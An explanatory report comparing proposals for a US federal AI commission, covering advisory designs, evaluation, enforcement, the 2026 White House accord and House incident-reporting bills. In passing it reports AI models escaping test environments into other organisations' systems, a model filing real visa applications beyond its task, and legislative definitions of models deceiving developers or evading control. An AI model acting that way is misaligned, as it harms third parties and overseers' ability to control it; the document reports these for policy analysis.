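# Proposals for a federal beneficial AI commission: advice, evaluation, consumer information and enforcement compared

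## What a federal beneficial AI commission would be, and what exists now

A federal beneficial AI commission would be a United States body tasked with keeping artificial intelligence (AI) safe and useful to the public. No such body exists, and no statute or founding text specifies its design. The name covers a range of designs that scholars, legislators and campaigners have proposed since at least 2014. The designs differ most on whether the commission could only advise and inform or could also issue binding orders.

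A commission without enforcement powers can publish reports, test results and warnings, but companies are free to ignore them. With enforcement powers, it can order a company to hand over documents, repair a product, take it off the market or pay a fine. A commission that can only publish would cost less and be easier to get through Congress. Whether it would be enough depends on how often companies would heed a warning when doing so costs them money.

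### The four functions

Four functions recur in the proposals.

- Advice means studying a question and recommending an answer. The body might hold hearings on whether doctors must tell patients when AI has had a part in their care, and then send Congress a draft rule.
- Evaluation means testing AI systems. Staff might spend two weeks trying to get a new model to break into a copy of a hospital's computer network, and record how far it got.
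- Consumer information means passing on to the public what the body knows. A parent choosing a chatbot for a child could look it up in a database of complaints.
- Enforcement means compelling companies to follow rules. The body might order a developer to withdraw a model until it has repaired a dangerous fault, and fine it for each day of delay.

Evaluation can be speech, like advice, or an order, like enforcement. If a developer volunteers its model for testing and the body publishes the result, the body is only speaking. If the law forbids the developer to release the model until it passes, which regulators call premarket approval, the same test is part of an order. Consumer information has some of the same ambiguity, since a body can write a safety label itself or compel the manufacturer to print one.

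Proposals for AI tend to borrow from three federal regulators that already do these jobs for other products. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) collects reports of injuries from household goods, sets safety standards and secures recalls. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether drugs and the riskier medical devices may go on sale, and watches for harm afterwards. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brings cases against companies that deceive consumers, treat them unfairly or stifle competition.

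### The forms a body can take

An advisory commission studies issues and makes recommendations but cannot bind anyone. Senators Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and Raphael Warnock, a Georgia Democrat, proposed one in July 2026. According to States Newsroom's *Bipartisan US Senate proposal on AI ethics panel good step but incomplete* (2026), their Human Dignity and Emerging Technologies Act would create a commission of 17 experts, from fields including religion and medicine, to hold public hearings and report to Congress. The bill would authorise $2 million a year for five years, and the commission would close in 2032. Congress has already established another advisory body by law, the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee.

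A regulatory commission has several members who decide by vote, and it can make binding rules, investigate and impose penalties. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) are examples. Congress wrote their statutes to let the President dismiss members only for stated faults such as neglect of duty. That protection was at issue in *Trump v. Slaughter*, which the Supreme Court decided in June 2026.

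An executive agency, such as the FDA within the Department of Health and Human Services, usually has a single head who answers to the President or a cabinet secretary. A non-profit is a private organisation with no public power of its own, though government can lend it some. For example, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority is a non-profit that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission.

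Congress could also strengthen an existing agency instead of creating a new one. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights (2024), which wants closer oversight of digital industries in general, would accept either a stronger FTC or a new stand-alone regulator. Proposed commissions also differ in what they would do. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont has introduced a bill for a seven-member commission that would manage a $7 trillion AI wealth fund, according to the Washington Examiner's *Sanders AI plan would create seven-member commission with vast influence over economy*. Its influence would come from the fund's money rather than from advice or safety rules.

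### What "beneficial" means

The term "beneficial AI" owes much of its popularity to the Asilomar AI Principles, 23 principles that researchers drew up in 2017 with the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology. The first principle sets the goal of AI research as "not undirected intelligence, but beneficial intelligence". For *Research for Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Conn (2017) asked experts about this principle and found that they agreed with the aim but disagreed about the word "beneficial". Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, objected that nobody had defined it, that people mean different things by it, and that hardly anything benefits everybody. John Havens, who ran an ethics initiative at the engineers' association IEEE, liked the word for a similar reason, since anyone who uses it has to say who benefits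 and what takes priority.

Havens's point works well for a research community and less well for a regulator. An advisory commission can spend a year studying who benefits, but a body that fines companies needs a test that a company can apply before it acts and a court can apply afterwards. "Beneficial" doesn't provide that test, so legislators who want binding rules have tended to define harm instead. The House bills of 2026 define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models) will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage.

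Cruz and Warnock's commission would only advise, so their bill could use a looser term, "human dignity". That wording still narrows the commission's work. Julian Jonker, who teaches business ethics at the University of Pennsylvania, told States Newsroom that the bill's focus on bioethics seemed to leave out lost jobs, deepfakes and online bots, which he thinks are what most people worry about with AI.

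### The line of descent

The earliest proposal was for an advisory body. In 2014 the law professor Ryan Calo proposed a federal robotics commission, chiefly to lend expertise to other parts of government. Proposals for an agency that would approve AI systems followed soon after. In 2016 Matthew Scherer suggested that an agency certify AI systems as safe and that makers of certified systems face lighter liability. In 2017 Andrew Tutt argued for "an FDA for algorithms" that could keep some algorithms off the market until trials had shown them to be safe.

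Bills for an AI commission reached Congress in 2023. The *National AI Commission Act* would have created a body to review the government's approach to AI and recommend changes. Its sponsors wanted all members in place within 45 days of enactment and a first meeting within 60. They also wanted eventual regulation and gave the commission the job of working out what kind, so they proposed an advisory body as the first step towards one that could issue orders. The bill did not become law. Senators Mark Warner and Mike Rounds have since taken the same approach to jobs and the economy with a bill for an Economy of the Future Commission, covered in FedScoop's *Warner, Rounds float federal commission to guide AI policymaking*.

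The proposal with the closest name comes from outside Congress, in Bob Topper's op-ed *Why we need a Federal Artificial Intelligence Commission*. Topper argues from the history of radio. In the 1920s stations chose their own frequencies and drowned one another out, until Congress set up the Federal Radio Commission in 1927 to assign frequencies and regulate ownership. This is a strong precedent for a commission that gives orders. It fits AI only in part, because radio stations were harming each other and so had reason to want a regulator, while much of the harm people fear from AI would fall on people outside the industry.

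Proposals came faster in 2026 and did not converge. In May, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a paper by student fellows at Dartmouth College (Verma, Salha and colleagues, 2026), called for a U.S. Agency for Artificial Intelligence that would regulate deployment. In the first days of June, according to Khan (2026) in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI, OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework a day later, and Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had a draft of the Great American AI Act in circulation. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has proposed an AI Regulatory Commission. By mid-September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills across the two chambers, according to Bullis (2026) in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*.

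One of the newer designs would have private auditors evaluate AI companies and public officials enforce the rules. *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, published by Bloomberg Government, advocates requiring large developers of frontier models to publish and follow plans for managing catastrophic risks, and to report serious safety incidents. Private auditors, called independent verification organizations, would check whether a company's safety practices are real and effective. Companies that broke the rules would face penalties, and state attorneys general could opt in to help enforce them.

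Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, describe political and industry leaders as toggling between promotion of AI, self-regulation by the industry and strict approval before release. That description seems to fit the record better than a steady move from advice to orders, because the purely advisory Cruz–Warnock bill is among the most recent proposals and a gatekeeping agency was proposed a decade earlier.

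### The position in December 2026

The United States has no dedicated AI regulator. Verma and colleagues describe the current arrangement as a fragmented mix of sector-specific federal oversight and inconsistent state laws, with no unified system for deciding when a deployment is safe. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department, tests AI models but does not regulate them.

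In place of a regulator there is a set of promises. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new term for AI of every kind. The six are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains, the text asks each company for four layers of control:

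1. controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its makers intend) during training and deployment;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing;
4. an independent committee of the board of directors that receives everyone's reports and sees to repairs.

The first layer includes making sure that models do not hack into other systems, a clause prompted by recent incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got from a test environment onto the internet and into other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents.

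The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though its text mentions the possibility of later "laws or regulations". Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the job as done.

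On 4 October Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, headed by the director of national intelligence and the FTC chairman, according to Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*. Its members met the six companies on 3 December and agreed a timetable for their pledges, which Reuters reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its outside auditor and announce how it will implement the technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. By the same day each company "will aim" to have the independent board committee meet and review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the timetable sets no deadline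 for the auditors to finish their work.

The accord covers one of the four functions, evaluation, and part of another, advice. Each company hires its own outside auditor, who reports to the company's board, and the signatories agreed to meet regularly to work out best practices. The accord gives consumers no right to information and gives no official the power to order anything. It could still do some good, because an auditor who finds a serious fault puts directors on notice, which is more than most of these companies had jointly promised before. But the commitments are voluntary, so a company that misses the December date would not be breaking any law.

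Congress may want more than promises. Democrats won both chambers in the November midterm elections and take control on 3 January 2027, with the power to subpoena witnesses and documents (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). Any bill that has not become law by then lapses, including the Cruz–Warnock bill, and its sponsors must reintroduce it under new committee chairs. In a Quinnipiac poll, 91 percent of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus*.

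The new majority has no single plan. In June, Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) found the party split between compromise with Republicans and sweeping regulation, and by late November several senators had their own plans. In a letter released on 19 November, John Hickenlooper of Colorado asked for a Senate select committee on AI, support for third-party evaluation, and consideration of a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) reports that Van Hollen of Maryland, who is challenging Chuck Schumer for majority leader, answered with a plan for a bipartisan joint committee of both chambers, mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies, and liability for developers. Sanders wants to pause advanced AI. In the House,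 two Democrats and a Republican are launching a caucus, an informal group of members, on AI safety and innovation.

Thomas Massie, an outgoing Republican representative from Kentucky, said on X that technology executives write the laws meant to restrain them and fund the campaigns of the legislators who pass those laws. This worry about regulatory capture, in which a regulator gradually comes to serve the industry it oversees, applies to any commission that Congress might create.

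A committee of legislators differs from a commission. It can summon executives, publish findings and draft laws, but it cannot order a company to withdraw a model. Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan also wants a joint committee, based on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy of 1946. The law that created that committee also created the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the nuclear programme under the committee's oversight. A joint committee on AI would, for now, have no such commission to oversee.

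Senate vote counts help explain why committees are so prominent in these plans. The Senate can set up a select committee by its own resolution, without the President's signature. A regulator with power to give orders needs a statute, which Trump can veto. Hickenlooper thinks Democrats could hold as many as 56 Senate seats. That is short of the 60 votes that Senate rules have long required to end debate on most bills, and well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

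## Advising researchers, agencies and Congress

An advisory commission would also require a statute, but a less contentious one, because a body that can only make recommendations doesn't threaten anyone's product. Republicans and Democrats have jointly sponsored each of the recent bills to create one. Whether anyone would act on the advice is harder to predict and depends partly on who receives it. Researchers can change how they work, agencies and courts can use the commission's expertise in decisions they already have the authority to make, and legislators can turn a recommendation into law.

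### Calo's robotics commission

In *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission*, a 2014 paper for Brookings, Ryan Calo bases his proposal on the investigation of Toyota cars that customers alleged had sped up on their own, killing or injuring people. By his account, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, found that floor mats could trap the accelerator pedal. Other experts suspected the software, and Congress told the Department of Transportation to look for an electronic cause. NHTSA had nobody who could untangle a modern car's software from its hardware, so it turned to NASA, whose engineers build partly autonomous machines for use on other planets. NASA cleared Toyota's software in February 2011.

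Calo thought this had worked once but could not become routine, because NASA has its own work to do. He also cited cases in which officials made mistakes because they had no one to consult. Nevada passed the first driverless-car law in 2011, but its definition of "autonomous vehicles" included ordinary cars with crash-avoidance systems, so the state had to repeal the law and write a new definition. The Federal Communications Commission had spent ten years studying radios that choose their own frequency without settling the question. The FDA may have approved surgical robots too quickly, on an analogy with keyhole surgery. Because some agencies moved too slowly and others too fast, Calo blamed a lack of knowledge rather than bureaucratic delay.

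His commission would start with a handful of engineers working alongside experts in law and policy. He gave it six tasks:

- direct federal money into basic robotics research;
- attract skilled technologists who would not otherwise work for government;
- advise other federal agencies, for example the Securities and Exchange Commission on high-speed trading;
- advise federal, state and local lawmakers;
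- bring together industry, government, academics and campaign groups;
- file friend-of-the-court briefs in cases that turn on complex software and hardware.

Calo's list does not include making rules. He wrote that robotics was a fledgling industry outside factories and the military, and he saw dangers but nothing that yet called for specific rules. He thought a general enforcement regime would do harm at that stage.

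He expected people to ask whether the country needed another agency. He answered that Congress had repeatedly built agencies around technologies, including radio, railways and flight, and that it would be odd for it to stop now. He took more seriously the suggestion that existing bodies, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology or the Congressional Research Service, could do the job. He conceded that they could in theory, but each serves one constituency or handles one kind of question, and he thought that scattering the expertise among them would make less sense as robots became more important.

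The novelist Cory Doctorow had raised a different doubt, that no legal principle would apply to a robot without applying equally to a computer. Calo replied that robots act on the world physically. If a word processor crashes and destroys a document, the owner cannot sue the software company, because the law restricts claims for purely economic loss. That restriction does not apply when a glitch injures someone. This reply applies less well to today's AI models, most of which have no body. Calo's fallback argument, that few civilian officials understand robots even if robots are only computers, applies better.

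The magazine Reason answered Calo in *Do We Really Need a Federal Robotics Commission?* The article accepted that he meant to create an adviser, but predicted that the commissioners would try to expand their budgets and powers over time. It warned that the result would do to robots and AI what the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had done to nuclear power. Calo had partly conceded the point, since he withheld rule-making only from the commission's first version and wanted it to be the kernel of an agency that could eventually regulate "in earnest".

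### Agencies, courts and researchers

Agencies are the easiest to serve of the audiences Calo had in mind. An agency with a problem asks for help, the commission lends an engineer, and the agency decides what to do under its own legal powers. The agency gets advice when it needs it and can act on it without new legislation.

Advising only on request is a weakness, because an agency may not know that it needs help. When drones began to spread, the Federal Aviation Administration at first avoided the privacy problem, saying that its expertise was in safety, so it would not have asked for advice on privacy. According to Calo, it began to consider privacy formally only after heavy outside pressure.

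A 2018 proposal from Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, partly addresses this. Its general counsel, Ryan Clough, wanted a federal authority that would look for gaps in the law itself, strengthen existing regulators, bring AI practitioners into the civil service and coordinate international policy. Calo had worried mostly about avoidable errors and other countries pulling ahead, while Clough was more concerned that AI misjudges people with little power more often than others, and that they have less recourse when it does. Like Calo, he did not propose a regulator. Axios explained in *How an AI agency could help government wrangle autonomous machines* that the authority would support sector regulators without sweeping rule-making power. Creating it would take legislation, though a President could set up parts of it by executive order.

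Under Clough's proposal, the authority would also guide agencies in buying AI, so that they protect public values and avoid dependence on one vendor. This is a practical way to give advice some force, because a company that wants the contract has to meet the agency's terms.

The commission can also advise courts, though less directly, by filing a brief that explains how a system works. The judge is free to disregard it.

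Researchers have less reason than agencies or Congress to follow a commission's advice, unless it comes with funding. A commission that awards grants, as Calo's would have done, could require recipients to follow particular safety practices, although Calo wanted the grants to support technical progress. Such conditions would influence university laboratories but have little effect on the companies that build frontier models, which raise their own capital.

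### Commissions that report to Congress

The commissions proposed in the 2023 and 2026 bills would mainly advise legislators. They differ in who sits on them, what they can find out, and whether anyone must reply to them.

| | National AI Commission Act (2023) | Economy of the Future Commission Act (2026) | Human Dignity and Emerging Technologies Act (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 20 | 10 voting, 4 non-voting | 17 |
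| Subpoena power | No | Yes | No |
| Reports due | 6, 12 and 24 months after all members are in place | 7 and 13 months after enactment | Every year |
| Who must reply | Nobody | Four cabinet secretaries, within 60 days | Nobody |
| Money | No sum named | $5.25 million in all | $2 million a year |
| Closes | 30 days after its last report | 120 days after its final report | 1 October 2032 |

The 2023 bill and the Economy of the Future bill each specify the question their commission must answer, and the commission dissolves after answering it. Under the *Human Dignity and Emerging Technologies Act* (2026), the Cruz–Warnock bill, the commission would last longer and choose many of its own subjects. Two congressional committees could also ask it to evaluate a federal science programme or policy.

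A short-lived commission is better suited to a fixed question than to one that keeps changing. If Congress had passed the 2023 bill on the day Representative Ted Lieu introduced it, and everyone had met their deadlines, the commission would have closed in the autumn of 2025, about a year before AI companies signed the White House accord.

The 2023 bill would have given each party ten seats on the commission. The President would have appointed eight members, but would have had to choose four of them from lists drawn up by the other party's leaders in Congress. Members needed a background in computer science, civil society, industry or government, and no single background could make up a majority.

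The Cruz–Warnock commission would be less evenly balanced. Congressional leaders and committees would fill 12 seats, six for each party, and the President would fill the other five. If everyone chose from their own side, the President's party would hold 11 of the 17 seats. Julian Jonker, the business ethicist who found the bill's focus too narrow, told States Newsroom that the commission could end up "fairly partisan" because one party controls the whole government. The tilt would probably outlast that control, since it comes from the President's five seats.

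Vardit Ravitsky, president of the Hastings Center for Bioethics, fully supports the bill but wants AI developers on the commission, because the members need to understand the technology. The bill lists technology as one of nine fields that members may come from, but doesn't require a member from that field. Seating developers also risks conflicts of interest. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018, had executives from Amazon, Google and Oracle among its 15 members, according to *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021). Such companies have a stake in what the government buys. The *Economy of the Future Commission Act of 2026* bars anyone with a personal or financial interest in the commission's work. The Cruz–Warnock commission would instead write its own conflict-of-interest policy, with rules on disclosure and recusal.

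All three bills require federal agencies to give the commission information on request. Agencies can also choose to do more. For example, the *Final Report* of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence thanks agencies for lending civilian and military staff.

Without subpoena power, a commission cannot compel companies to provide evidence and must rely on public documents and voluntary testimony. That may be enough for Cruz and Warnock's subject, since doctors, patients and philosophers will talk willingly about whether a chatbot should act as a therapist. It is not enough for investigating whether a developer's test environment can contain its models, because the evidence is in the developer's files. Under the 2023 bill, a commission that could not get testimony or documents would have reported the failure to the relevant committees of Congress, which can issue subpoenas.

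The Economy of the Future bill would give an advisory body subpoena power directly. Its two co-chairs, one from each party, could sign subpoenas for witnesses and documents, and anyone who defied one would be subject to the contempt of Congress statutes. Mark Warner and Mike Rounds introduced the bill in the Senate in March 2026. Jay Obernolte and Sara Jacobs introduced a House version in April, according to Ripon Advance's *New AI commission would be established under Obernolte's bill* (2026).

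The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires outside committees that advise the President and executive agencies to have a charter and a balanced membership, and normally to meet in public and open their papers to inspection. Commissions that Congress creates within the legislative branch to advise itself generally fall outside the Act. The Economy of the Future bill explicitly exempts its commission from both the Act and the Freedom of Information Act. Companies may speak more freely in private, but outsiders who suspected capture would struggle to check whom the commission had listened to. The Cruz–Warnock bill has no such exemption and calls for public hearings.

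The 2023 commission's final report was to set out a complete, binding framework for regulating AI. Cruz and Warnock's commission would write principles, advisory opinions and an annual report, in which members could record dissents. Its task is to "defend the inherent dignity of the human person" in federal science and technology policy, so its recommendations would mostly concern the actions of government rather than companies. Jonker noted that the bill also omits the environmental and economic effects of data centres. In the Senate Commerce Committee's summary of the bill (2026), the sponsors present the commission as a way to sustain a national conversation, which it could do without changing any law.

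Only the Economy of the Future bill requires anyone to respond. The secretaries of the Treasury, Commerce, Labor and Education would each have to send Congress a written assessment of the final report, though they could reject the whole report.

Zoë Baird, who advised the Commerce secretary on technology in the Biden administration, wants something faster. In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (2026), which she published in October, she proposes a commission of congressional committee leaders, former officials, independent experts, and public-interest and industry representatives, including AI developers. It would make its first report within six months and take up four questions:

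1. What should the federal government's role be, and what abilities does it have or need to build?
2. What responsibilities should fall on those who develop AI and those who deploy it, and how should government enforce them?
3. How should developers, agencies and allies share information about risks?
4. Which international agreements are most urgent, including with China?

Baird wants Congress to require government safety review and independent reviewers inside AI companies right away, without waiting for the answers.

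Baird's case rests on two precedents. After the Cold War, a congressional commission proposed redirecting the intelligence agencies towards new threats such as international terrorism, years before most Americans took that threat seriously. After the September 2001 attacks, a private task force convened by her foundation published a plan for sharing intelligence between agencies. The 9/11 Commission adopted its recommendations, and they became law. These precedents are less encouraging than she suggests. Although the first commission saw the danger early, the government still needed a second round of advice after the attacks. The attacks probably did more to get the task force's plan enacted than the quality of the plan did.

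### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress once had a permanent adviser on technology, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). It created the office in 1972, partly because legislators felt at a disadvantage against the experts in executive agencies. The Congressional Research Service, which does research for members of Congress, describes this history in *The Office of Technology Assessment*.

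The chair of any congressional committee could request a study from the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), alone or on behalf of the committee's senior minority member. A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, set OTA's policy and could issue subpoenas. OTA's staff and contractors gathered evidence, consulted outside panels and wrote a report that laid out options without recommending one. Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, later defended that restraint, arguing that members of Congress often don't want to be told what to do and would rather have a trustworthy account of the pros and cons.

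OTA produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents in a little over two decades. In 2019 prices, its budget roughly quadrupled, from $8.6 million in 1974 ($2 million at the time) to a peak of $35.1 million in 1992. This growth partly fits Reason's prediction about advisory bodies, but OTA never became a regulator, and from 1985 Congress held it to 143 staff. Cruz and Warnock's commission would also get $2 million a year, which is now worth less than a quarter of what it was when OTA started.

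Supporters credited OTA with shaping laws on energy, health, the environment and national security. But *Can the Office of Technology Assessment Be Privatized?*, in *The Scientist*, found that OTA's reports had a clear, identifiable impact only occasionally. A thorough study with outside review could take 18 months or more, and Congress had sometimes decided by then.

Accusations of bias did more lasting damage. Critics called OTA partisan even though its board was evenly split between the parties. OTA doubted that President Reagan's planned missile shield would work. In 1984 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, praised the office's general quality control but alleged that one of its divisions had set out to discredit the shield. Senator Jesse Helms later called OTA's work on the subject "pernicious and distorted". Representative Rush Holt thought OTA could see that the technology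 would not work as claimed and had said so. An adviser on AI would face the same problem as soon as it reached a firm conclusion about something that a President or a rich industry wanted.

In 1995 a new Republican majority that was cutting the size of government withdrew OTA's funding. Representative Ron Packard, who led the effort in the House, agreed that OTA had done a good job but said that other bodies duplicated its work. Congress did not pass a compromise that would have moved most of OTA's analysts into the Congressional Research Service on a budget a third smaller. OTA closed on 29 September 1995 (OTA, 1996).

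Later evidence weakens Packard's argument. The Government Accountability Office, one of the bodies meant to take over OTA's work, produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019. OTA's 750 documents include many short papers, so the two totals aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is very large. The law that created OTA is still in force, so Congress would only need to fund the office to revive it. The House approved $6 million for this in 2019, but the final spending act omitted it.

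### How often governments take the advice

Because OTA offered options, nobody can calculate how often Congress followed it. Other bodies make recommendations that people can count.

The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress set up to plan the country's defence against cyberattacks, made 82 recommendations in March 2020. It was unusually well placed to get them enacted because its co-chairs, Senator Angus King and Representative Mike Gallagher, were sitting legislators and could use the annual defence act, a bill that Congress passes every year. Senator King's office announced that 26 of the recommendations had gone into the 2021 defence act, including the commission's top priority, a National Cyber Director.

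Enactment was only a first step. MeriTalk reported that an early progress review counted 22 percent of the 82 recommendations, or about 18, as implemented. The figure was 48 percent by 2024, but it fell to about 35 percent in the *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* from FDD, the think tank that now publishes the count. Another 34 percent were close to implementation. According to HSToday's *U.S. Cybersecurity Progress Stalls* (2025), nearly a quarter of the completed recommendations had lost that status, and the reviewers wanted funding restored to the government's cybersecurity agency. A recommendation to build up an office stays implemented only while the office is funded. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy noted in a review of an earlier count that Congress had not taken up a proposal to bring back OTA.

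The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence used the same route. According to *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear*, many of its recommendations were already being carried out when it disbanded in 2021, but "many" is too vague to convert into a rate. The commission stayed on for about six months after its final report to promote its proposals. Its executive director, Yll Bajraktari, told Defense Daily that this would let it see through some of the "low-hanging fruit". He hoped the White House and Congress would act on the bigger changes.

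The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and is separate from the agencies that regulate transport, reports much better results. It has long estimated that recipients accept about four in five of its recommendations. But its work is different in kind, because an NTSB recommendation usually follows a particular crash, asks for a particular repair or rule, and goes to a named recipient. When that recipient is the Department of Transportation, the law requires the secretary to reply in writing within 90 days and to give reasons for any refusal.

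These figures are a poor basis for comparing the quality of the NTSB's advice with that of the Solarium Commission's. "Accepted" is an easier standard to meet than "fully implemented". Both counts also give a small procedural fix the same weight as a new federal office, so a body can raise its rate by asking for less. Governments would have made some of the recommended changes anyway. The rates also don't measure results, since the government could enact all of a commission's recommendations without making the country any safer from hackers.

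The rates are more useful as evidence about design. The Solarium Commission got proposals into law quickly because legislators sat on it and had a bill to put them in. The NTSB's advice is considered partly because a named official has to answer it. Baird's commission would include legislators, and the Economy of the Future commission would have both legislators and a duty to reply. Cruz and Warnock's bill guarantees neither, though adding a 90-day deadline for agencies to respond would cost almost nothing.

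A deadline of that kind would bind only officials. The Cruz–Warnock bill gives its commission no power to "compel action" or regulate a private person, so an AI company that received a recommendation would not even have to acknowledge it.

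## Anticipating worst-case misuse

A body that can only advise may still prevent harm if it works out how people could misuse a new AI capability and warns those able to stop them. Most answers to the question "what is the worst someone could do with this?" are too vague to act on, so a public body would have to make its warnings specific enough to use and deliver them in time.

### From a scenario to a warning

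Take an attack on a water company's computers as an example. The work has five steps.

1. List who might do it and what they want. A criminal gang wants a ransom, while a hostile state may want to cut off a city's water.
2. Find what stops them now. If the gang has a motive and money but no skilled hackers, a model that supplies the skill removes the bottleneck. A model that only writes the ransom note changes very little.
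3. Set a warning threshold, which is an observable result that everyone agrees in advance will trigger action. It might be a model breaking into a copy of a utility's network without expert help, as measured by a government laboratory.
4. Decide who hears about it and in how much detail. The utility needs to know which equipment to repair, and the public can manage with less.
5. Revise the list after incidents, including those that nobody foresaw.

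Events in 2026 have already forced one revision to the question, which assumes that "someone" means to do harm. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model meant to fill in a practice copy of a government form found the real one on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there between May and August. Nobody had hacked the model or told it to do this. A list of actors therefore has to include a developer running an ordinary test.

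### How the House bills define the worst case

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan have twice drafted legislation that includes a version of a warning threshold. Their June draft, *The Great American AI Act* (2026), covered many subjects. In July Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which covers only frontier models. It went to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and will lapse on 3 January unless Congress passes it first.

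The July bill's definition of catastrophic risk adds several conditions to the casualty and damage thresholds. The risk must be "foreseeable and material", the harm must come from a single incident to which the model would "materially contribute", and the model must do one of the following:

- give help that is "not publicly available" in developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
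- act with "no meaningful human oversight" in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The phrase "not publicly available" is a legal version of the bottleneck test. The July bill goes further and excludes risk from information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere. This exclusion makes sense for a model that repeats a textbook, but less sense for one that gathers scattered facts, puts them in order and corrects the user's mistakes, because this kind of tutoring can remove a bottleneck without revealing anything secret. A court might count tutoring as "assistance" rather than "information", but the bill leaves this open.

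A developer's duty to report depends on a separate term, "critical safety incident", which the sponsors changed between June and July.

| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals, alters or gets unauthorised access to model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | Reportable | Reportable |
| Loss of control of a model | Reportable | Reportable |
| "A failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures" | Reportable | Not listed |
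| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about | Not listed | Reportable |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls | Not listed | Reportable if it shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" and no test was designed to elicit it |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has grounds for a "reasonable belief" that an incident occurred |
| Deadline if death or serious physical injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours |

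Ordinary reports would go to the Commerce Department, and the 24-hour reports to a law enforcement agency. *У США хочуть зобов’язати AI-компанії повідомляти про небезпечні збої* (2026), an article on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, describes a competing bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, with a seven-day deadline. That bill would require the department to pass the most serious cases on to Congress within 48 hours.

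The June wording on failed safeguards was probably too broad. Users routinely get models past their safeguards, and reporting every such failure would make the serious ones hard to find. But the July bill has no replacement to cover cases where a safeguard fails badly and harm is avoided only by luck.

The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that three of the four July triggers still require no harm. It interprets "loss of control" as covering any model that breaks out of its testing environment. That is a natural reading, but the bill does not define the phrase, and a developer's lawyers could argue for a narrower one. California's existing law is weaker. According to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, by the legal think tank LawAI, developers there have to report stolen weights or loss of control only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury.

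LawAI also criticises California for asking developers to judge whether a model's deception shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", since no developer can do so with confidence. The July bill uses the same words. LawAI prefers observable triggers, such as a model getting around its developer's controls or carrying out a cyberattack on its own.

The FRONTIER Act's definitions matter more because the Act would stop states from adding incident-reporting duties. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* names laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets. If the federal definition missed something, a state could not easily add it.

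### Near misses and late discoveries

On 19 November 2026 Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published a rival outline, which the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs announced in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). It would add near misses to what developers report. Federal guidance already defines the term. In October the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary practices for developers who train and test AI agents. Hoefer explains that the guidance defines a "control incident" as an agent taking significant actions, without instructions, that compromise its operator's controls, and a near miss as an event that stopped short of this but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

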